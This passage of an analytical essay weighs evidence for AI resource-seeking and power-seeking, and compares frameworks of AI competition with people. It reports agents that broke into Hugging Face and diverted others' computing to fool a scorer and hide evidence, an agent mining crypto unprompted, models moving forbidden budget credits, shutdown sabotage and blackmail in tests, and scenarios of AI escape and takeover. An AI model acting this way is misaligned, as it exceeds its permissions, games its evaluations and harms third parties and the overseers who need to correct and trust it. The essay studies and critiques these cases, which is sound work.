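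ROME's mining resembles instrumental convergence in that money and computing power are standard examples of convergent resources, and nobody had permitted the mining or prompted ROME to do it. But the team also says that ROME's tasks didn't require it. They call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" without saying what it was instrumental to, and they describe no way for ROME to spend the money. The mining also diverted computing power from ROME's training.

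News reports attributed a motive to ROME that the team's account of the incident does not include. Oramas (2026), in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training*, wrote that ROME had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), suggests an escape plan, though the article describes the behaviour as a surprise that emerged in training.

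ROME had learned from an enormous amount of code, and reinforcement learning encourages a system to try many different actions. It may have tried mining as one of them, without any financial purpose. Or it may have had a use for the money that nobody has identified. The team doesn't say how often the mining happened and quotes none of ROME's reasoning about it. The case shows that an agent can divert valuable resources without being asked, but it is weak evidence that the agent did so as a means to its goal.

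### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent research firms published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The evaluation organisation METR, working with a researcher from Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

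OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. The agents could pass such a task only by fooling the automatic scorer, so they worked together on ways to do that. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

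The agents had already worked out how to produce answers that looked correct, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of them broke into a company's computers to get around such a check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set one up, so the break-in may have been unnecessary.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the shared message board for some time before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A comment on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, points out one agent that refused to take part after noticing that another was uploading malicious data.

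This is much clearer evidence than ROME of AI agents using unauthorised means to reach a goal. The instructions restricted the agents to a particular way of solving each task, and their reasoning repeatedly connects the attack to the score they sought. They also took some resources in the ordinary sense. They used computing power that a customer of the cloud company Modal had rented, and they gained administrator rights on one of OpenAI's internal systems. But they used the rented computer mainly to reach the internet, and they mainly sought information from Hugging Face. Copying information doesn't deprive its owner of it, though the people whose computers the agents broke into were still harmed. METR's main findings include no attempt to stockpile money or processors. The attack died down after many of the agents' runs had ended and it had turned up little about the scorer.

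Some agents even volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Recruiting agents looked for volunteers with little time left, who had less to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to agree. METR attributes part of the behaviour to a general inclination to help other agents. In the usual argument, each agent pursues its own goal by whatever means work best, which doesn't quite describe this group.

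The rival explanations are also hard to dismiss. Impossible tasks are a defect in the test. Agents that joined the message board received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration, and OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May. So the behaviour could be a habit that training had rewarded. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that finding out would require investigators to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed.

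The investigation had limitations. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the report notes any removal that is important to its conclusions. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it tended to describe the agents' behaviour too charitably.

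### Do AI systems mind being switched off?

The most famous tests concern self-preservation. Some models sabotaged a shutdown so they could keep solving maths problems, and Claude, in a simulated office, blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that later work traced much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions, and critics object that the blackmail test's scenario strongly steered the model towards blackmail.

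The philosopher Maarten Boudry, one of these critics, argues in an essay for Human Progress that AI systems have no reason to fear being switched off. Like "Don't Fear the Terminator", his essay starts from the fact that AI systems did not evolve by natural selection. He compares their history to the domestication of animals, since developers choose which systems to keep and favour the obedient ones. No chess program has ever resisted being unplugged when it was about to win. In his view, the program's "goal" lasts for a single game, or even a single move, and people who expect it to protect itself are imagining a creature like themselves.

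Boudry explains the blackmail as storytelling. The model's input included evidence of an affair from the executive's email, information that the model would be erased in a few hours, and messages from colleagues who talked about it like a friend facing execution. He argues that a system trained to continue stories will naturally continue this one with blackmail. He still thinks people shouldn't give such a system unrestricted access to their email and bank accounts, because an AI that is only playing a blackmailer can do real damage. He also expects that AI systems would develop a drive to survive if they began copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

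He is persuasive about the blackmail test, but less so about instrumental convergence in general. The thesis doesn't require a drive to survive, as Omohundro's chess robot illustrates, and GLM-5.1 didn't have to fear anything to move 500 credits. Unlike an ordinary chess program, current AI agents can read about the accounts, deadlines and controls that affect their work.

Boudry also suggests that developers tell a system to pursue its goal only within certain limits, and set its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. The July incident shows how such a rule can go wrong. Under ExploitGym's instructions, an agent would fail if it solved a task in any way but the intended one. Many agents responded by looking for ways to hide what they had done. A penalty deters an agent only if the agent expects to be caught, and this one also gave agents a reason to tamper with the evidence. This doesn't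 show that Boudry's clause would fail, since shutdown may be easier to monitor than cheating, but developers would have to enforce the clause as well as write it.

### Tasks too short for hoarding

Someone who accepts the convergence thesis has a ready explanation for why nobody has caught an AI system hoarding. Most tests end before hoarding would pay. Suppose an agent has *T* hours of work to do, and that it could spend *k* hours acquiring extra computers that would make it *m* times as fast. The extra computers save time only if

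k + T/m < T, or T > km/(m − 1).

If acquiring extra resources takes an agent three hours and doubles its speed, they are worth acquiring only for jobs that would otherwise take more than six hours. An agent with a two-hour job should not acquire them, even if nobody would object.

Azarm and colleagues similarly suggest that their runs may have been too short for instrumental convergence to appear, since they allowed at most 25 turns per task and ten tasks per run. They recommend tests that last days or weeks. In their data, power-seeking occurred in 8.7 per cent of the tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. That fits their explanation, but a task can also take many turns because it is difficult or the model is confused, and Gemini's mistakes may account for part of the difference.

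The July agents worked for days and acquired far more than any model in the short tests. They built shared tools, took over outside computing power and found passwords. Long tasks may have encouraged this, but so may impossible ones, and we can't separate the two effects using this incident. Task length is a reasonable explanation for why short tests would find little hoarding whether or not the thesis is true, but it gives no reason to think that longer tests would find more.

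### Which premises the evidence bears on

The evidence most strongly supports premise 1, that some AI systems will pursue goals. Agents that keep working on a task for days, and try another method when the first fails, behave enough like goal-seekers for the argument's purposes, at least until the task ends.

The evidence for Premise 2 is weaker. The experiments give some support to what Thorstad calls goal pursuit, since models do sometimes take useful things that the rules put off limits, but they rarely do so when an approved method works. Under the thesis, systems with very different final goals would also behave alike, but nearly all the systems tested had much the same kind of final goal, which was to complete an assigned job. Testing convergence properly would mean giving otherwise similar systems very different goals and checking whether they sought the same resources. None of this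 evidence comes close to showing Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit, in which systems would seek so much that humanity permanently lost its power.

The experiments don't test whether resources are scarce or whether people need them, because the designers decided both in advance. For example, if the designers assign 500 credits to another team and a model moves them, that team has 500 fewer.

Premise 5 is that AI systems will give too little weight to what people lose. GLM-5.1 apparently gave the other team's budget less weight than its own unfinished job, and most of the July agents gave too little weight to Hugging Face's right to be left alone. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not take the credits. A model that breaks a budget rule may still give great weight to human lives, so we can't infer from these cases how a powerful system would treat people if the stakes were much higher.

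A small follow-up experiment bears on premise 6, that taking resources would suit AI systems better than trading or doing without. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues returned to the two Gemini models and three of the jobs in which models had taken the shortcut most often, with the approved method blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. When they could instead file an approved report that the job was blocked, and have it count as completing the job, they took the shortcut in only 4. A plain reminder of the rules worked equally well. The report made doing without more attractive, which is the quantity *t* in the inequality for premise 6, and the models mostly responded as the inequality predicts. (In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut, finished the job and then filed the report as well.)

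Taking the credits was also easy, since the tool for moving them was already on the computer and no one from the other team was there to object. Real owners can fight back, as Hugging Face did when it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Transcripts METR examined confirm that the agents couldn't get back in.

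## How else can the same competition be described?

In the standard argument, AI systems compete with people because energy, land and chips are useful for almost any goal. Other writers describe the same prospect as a struggle for control, as building on somebody's habitat, as competition between species, or as an economy that no longer depends on people. In a fifth description, there is no rival. The descriptions differ on whether an AI system needs goals of its own, how quickly people would lose out and what would prevent it.

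An invented region makes the differences easier to see. Its power stations can supply 10 gigawatts today and will be able to supply twice that in twenty years. Homes, hospitals, farms and ordinary businesses use a steady 8 gigawatts. Data centres use 1 gigawatt and want 20 per cent more each year. In year *t* the region runs short if

1.2ᵗ + 8 > 10 × 2^(t/20),

which first happens at about year ten, when the data centres want 6.2 gigawatts and the whole supply is 14.1. By year twenty they want 38 gigawatts, nearly twice what the region can produce. Meanwhile, AI systems take over most office work and the running of the grid. From year ten somebody has to go without.

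### A contest for control

Carlsmith treats resources as one kind of power. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he defines power loosely, as whatever would be useful in a particular setting to many kinds of agents with many different aims. This includes money, energy and computing power, as well as skilled workers and social influence.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an electrical grid's designers want an AI system to supply towns A and B, but a fault in the system's objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. Town B may suffer badly, but Carlsmith doesn't see this as a threat to humanity's future. He would worry much more if the system broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted when engineers tried to remove it. Contamination from a nuclear accident, by contrast, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

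Town B loses its electricity to a system that isn't seeking power, whereas a system that resisted removal would be seeking power even if both towns had all the electricity they wanted. Carlsmith's description therefore predicts trouble that has little to do with scarcity. In year three, seven years before anyone runs short of electricity, the AI system that runs the region's grid might try to make itself impossible to remove.

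Such a system might also take things it can't use. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, but they learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The hiders had no obvious use for the ramps, but the seekers could have used them to get past the hiders' defences. Similarly, a system that expected people to oppose it might take over a power station to keep them from using it, even if it didn't need the electricity.

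This description requires AI systems that plan in pursuit of objectives and understand what power would let them do, but they needn't always be ambitious. Carlsmith observes that most people would never try to start a billion-dollar company but would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque. The region's system might likewise behave well until control became easy to get.

The broad definition of power also has a weakness. Carlsmith says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", so even if we know that a system will seek power, we can infer little about whether it will seek electricity in particular. Thorstad's doubts about inferring that a system will pursue something because it is useful apply here too. Carlsmith also lists his concepts of planning and strategic awareness among the parts of the argument most likely to mislead. A system could have a bad objective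 and still never consider plans that involve seeking power, perhaps because training had penalised them. He thinks this would be great news but suspects that arranging it would be "a delicate dance". In April 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later at more than 10 per cent, while calling such estimates highly unstable.

His remedy has two parts, which can make up for each other's failures. Designers should give a system objectives that don't lead it to seek power in some set of situations, and keep it out of all others. The region's engineers might therefore let the system choose which lines to switch on, but not sign contracts or change its own software.

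### Atoms and habitat

In the best-known description of the competition, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He had in mind an AI that could rearrange the matter of the solar system and so would not need robot armies or blackmail. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes a later version in which Yudkowsky calls leaving people alive an opportunity cost, meaning that the AI would give up whatever else it could have made from them.

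Taken literally, the sentence refers to the matter in human bodies, which is the least valuable resource people have. Eight billion human bodies weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, so an AI that wanted matter would do better to start with other material, such as the rock in a hill. The land and energy that people use are worth far more, and competition for them is better compared to how people treat wildlife. A developer who builds a warehouse on a heath where nightjars nest wants the land, and has nothing against the birds and no use for their eggs. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

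The habitat comparison implies losses that neither the atoms sentence nor a contest for control would suggest. Nightjars lose what the developer takes and also whatever he happens to spoil. Similarly, the region's data centres might leave the hospitals their electricity but warm the river until the fish die, or use so much water for cooling that farms fail. The AI wouldn't threaten or bargain with anyone beforehand. For such losses to occur, it must have goals and enough ability to transform its surroundings in pursuit of them, but it needn't want power over anyone.

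In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares add power-seeking to this picture. An indifferent superintelligence would want to prevent people from building a rival and to have a power supply that they couldn't interrupt. They imagine self-replicating factories on the floor of shallow seas, running on geothermal heat or fusion. Other things being equal, the AI would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong in a week. So they would not expect a twenty-year squeeze on the region's grid. The grid's figures might look normal while the AI built its own supply elsewhere, and then everyone would lose their electricity at about the same time.

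Because they expect no gradual shortage that people could respond to, they argue that people have to act before anyone builds such a system. Soares says that building one soon, with anything like present methods, "would be a death sentence".

Indifference does harm only where one party's projects conflict with another's needs. People are indifferent to most plankton, for example, and most plankton are unharmed. The comparison with wildlife therefore assumes that the AI's projects will spread over the places and supplies people depend on. It also assumes a large difference in ability, which intelligence alone may not produce. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A developer who cares nothing for nightjars may still have to change his plans if other people care about them and can take him to court. People might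 protect themselves from an indifferent AI in the same way, if somebody was strong enough to make it comply.

### Wild animals or farm animals

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) gives a reason to expect competition even if no AI system plans for it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA. Companies already use many different AI systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that sell.

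The conditions also don't require goals. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke has no plan, but flukes whose hosts climbed left more descendants. Hendrycks calls an AI system "selfish" if its behaviour helps its design spread at people's expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

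He asks readers to imagine two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so tightly woven into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. Operators will remove the first more often, so the second will spread. He expects especially savvy agents to embed themselves in power grids, among other places. The Price equation, which he cites as the central equation of evolution, shows how this could happen in the region. If copies keep the traits of the originals, the average value of a trait *z* changes in each generation by

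Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where *w* is the number of copies that each variant leaves and w̄ is its average. The covariance is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies.

Suppose 10 per cent of a region's grid controllers are hard to remove. Each year operators keep 95 per cent of these and 80 per cent of the others, and replace the rest with copies of those they kept. The share that is hard to remove rises to 11.7 per cent after one year and about 78 per cent after twenty, even though nobody chose this outcome and no controller resisted anything. By the time electricity runs short, the region may be unable to switch off the systems using it.

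The same equation gives the opposite result if operators prefer controllers that are easy to remove. With the two percentages swapped, the share falls to about 0.4 per cent. Boudry and Friederich expect something closer to this in *The Selfish Machine?*. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian, and make the same comparison with domestication as Boudry does in his essay on shutdown. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Boudry argued that even a highly competitive race is unlikely to make AI systems selfish.

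Boudry still takes natural selection more seriously than instrumental convergence. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works in software as well as in living things, whereas the case for convergence rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. His essay for Human Progress suggests banning AI systems that can copy themselves, to keep AI from running wild as farm animals sometimes do. Hendrycks doubts that careful developers can withstand competition from careless ones, so he proposes more remedies, including limits on what agents may do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

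Boudry and Friederich have the stronger argument for faults in AI systems that show up quickly and hurt the buyer, and Hendrycks has the stronger one for faults that show up late or hurt someone else. A farmer whose bull gores people has every reason to breed from a calmer one. But a grid operator who buys the cheapest controller may not discover for ten years that nobody can remove it, and by then the loss may fall on somebody else.

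Hendrycks's use of "selfish" is also very broad. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, applies the word even to AI that helps people develop more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, so a forecast of selfish AI may be less alarming than it sounds.

### Outbid by docile machines

Even tame animals can displace people. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, landlords in the Scottish Highlands evicted many of their tenants to make room for sheep. The sheep weren't trying to take the land, but they brought in more money than the tenants did.

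*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk for a whole society. About 60 per cent of American national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the total. The economy supplies people with coffee and heating largely because they have wages to spend. Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which gives them a reason to listen. If AI does most work better and more cheaply, both kinds of dependence weaken, even if no AI system rebels or seizes anything.

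The region might look prosperous at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Firms and students would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, so the region might run out of human grid engineers before it could safely do without them. After year ten, data centres outbid households whose earnings have fallen. The council could reserve electricity for residents, but by then most of its revenue comes from taxing the data centres, and their owners might threaten to build elsewhere.

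Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people stay well off but direct less and less of the economy. If the region's residents and ordinary businesses still had their 8 gigawatts in year twenty, their share of the supply would have fallen from 80 to 40 per cent. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities, though entertainment might be almost free. Either could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

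Their proposals include measuring how much of the economy AI accounts for, taxing its revenues, restricting its ownership of assets and strengthening democratic institutions. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, since companies have more reason to get around a limit the more profit it prevents. Public payments could replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise assigns much of the work to managing how society adopts AI and meeting the needs of people it has displaced.

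It is less clear who would be bidding against the households. If AI systems own nothing and want nothing, the data centres' money belongs to shareholders, some of whom may live in the region. Some people would then lose to other people, which could be terrible for the losers without disempowering humanity. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems may come to make most investment decisions, too fast for anyone to supervise, and that some may effectively own themselves. This could happen, but Kulveit and colleagues have to explain why owners would give up control of something so profitable, and competition between firms only partly explains it.

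The pace is also open to question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose their influence. In the region, data centres would have to keep growing through a decade of rising bills and lost jobs. But residents who still have votes might refuse to allow new data centres, and a shortage of electricity would slow the technology that was displacing them.

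### AI as something people direct

Drexler thinks most talk of AI rivals starts from the wrong picture. *The Resource Frame*, which he revised in January 2026, contrasts two ways of thinking about AI. In the "creature frame", a capable AI is a being that preserves itself, pursues its own ends and competes for resources. In the "resource frame", AI is a pool of abilities that people can shape, combine and direct. By "resource" he means AI capability itself, not the electricity or land that people and AI systems might compete for.

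Like Boudry, he traces the mistake to biology, since natural selection favours animals that keep themselves alive. Developers instead choose parameters, designs and training methods by how well they perform tasks, and a system's own persistence isn't part of the objective. Unlike an animal, a program doesn't have to act to survive and can sit unused on a disk for a year. Many applications also combine dozens of models that start up for one job and then stop, so it's hard to say which one would be the creature.

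Drexler accepts the arguments for instrumental convergence when their conditions hold, but he stresses that they apply only to systems that act on final goals. He also accepts that a model can learn power-hungry behavior from the human writing it trains on. But he denies that a drive to survive will appear by default as systems become more capable.

On this view, demand for electricity grows because people and companies keep asking for more, not because anything in the region's data centres wants it. Drexler is not entirely reassured. Developers select AI systems for pleasing people, much as breeders selected dogs that stay puppyish, and he worries about systems that are very good at giving people what they appear to want. By year fifteen, some residents might be unable to heat their homes while data centres used the electricity to run digital companions that other residents couldn't stop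 using. If those customers cancelled their subscriptions, the demand would disappear, whereas a power-seeking system would look for another way to keep its supply.

Drexler proposes dividing up the work. Some AI systems would draft plans for the grid, and people would choose one. Other systems would carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and budget, and still others would check the results. People already build bridges in roughly this way, and he thinks the arrangement could work with systems far more capable than any person. He claims only that it would reduce the risk.

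Drexler also argues that the burden of proof favours him, because people who hold the creature frame have to show that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerously autonomous, while he only has to show that some safe designs exist. But the argument about resource competition requires only that *some* AI systems pursue goals of their own. A well-organised grid in one region doesn't prevent the next region from building something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing a score that people had set for them, and that was enough to lead them to go after other people's computers.

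### Three policies for the region

Building more power stations is the obvious response to a shortage. If supply quadrupled over the twenty years instead of doubling, the region would run short at about year eighteen instead of year ten. That would help households a great deal if the problem was that they couldn't pay, or that people were asking for too much. It would do little about an indifferent AI with open-ended wants, and it would give a power-seeking AI more to take.

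An off-switch is most useful against a power-seeking system, if engineers install it early and can keep control of it. If Hendrycks is right, off-switches will last only while buyers prefer systems that have them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the switch might work but nobody would press it, because pressing it would deprive the region of its tax revenue and the systems that ran its hospitals.

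Finally, the council could reserve 8 gigawatts for residents by law. This deals directly with economic displacement, as long as the council is willing to enforce the law. It would also suit Drexler's forecast, in which the companies using the electricity answer to courts. The law would protect residents from a superintelligence that is indifferent to people only to the extent that someone could force it to comply.

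| Description | What drives the competition | Must AI have goals of its own? | Forecast for the region | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (Carlsmith) | Control helps with most objectives | Yes, and it must understand what power brings | Calm, then a struggle over who runs the grid, perhaps before any shortage | Safer objectives and limits on the situations a system meets | "Power" covers almost anything useful |
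| Indifference (Yudkowsky and Soares) | AI has other uses for what people need | Yes | Little warning, then a sudden loss of supply | Don't build superintelligence with present methods | Indifference often does no harm |
| Natural selection (Hendrycks) | Systems that spread at people's expense outnumber the rest | No | Controllers become harder to remove each year | Constraints, regulation and cooperative institutions | People may select for obedience, as Boudry and Friederich argue |
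| Economic displacement (Kulveit and colleagues) | People lose the income and influence that their work gave them | No | Prosperity, then bills that residents can't pay | Taxes, limits on AI ownership and stronger democratic control | Unclear who outbids people if AI wants nothing |
| Resource frame (Drexler) | People direct AI towards competing or harmful ends | No | Demand follows what customers ask for | Divide planning, choice, action and checking | Some people may build autonomous agents anyway |

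### If AI systems never form long-term goals

Carlsmith's description would be much less convincing if AI systems had only short-term goals. His definition of a planning system doesn't require long-term objectives, but a system doing a short task has little reason to hoard resources. Similarly, a controller whose goal expired at midnight would have little reason to prepare for a struggle lasting years.

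The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would also disappear, since it claims the stars because its preferences are never fully satisfied. A modest version of the habitat comparison would remain, because a company can spoil a river with machines that want nothing, though the indifference would be the company's.

The other three descriptions would still apply if premise 1 of the standard argument were false. Gradual disempowerment requires only that AI systems do people's work more cheaply, and Drexler already assumes that AI has no lasting aims by default. In both cases the region could still run short of electricity, but AI systems would mostly be the means by which some people, or the companies they own, took it from others.

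Hendrycks's description differs in that competitors don't need aims. Two oaks can compete for light without wanting it. If some AI designs spread because people found them hard to remove, those designs could keep using electricity that people needed, even if no system had a goal that lasted beyond its current task. Boudry and Friederich's reply still applies, because breeders can select against a trait whether or not the animal has plans.
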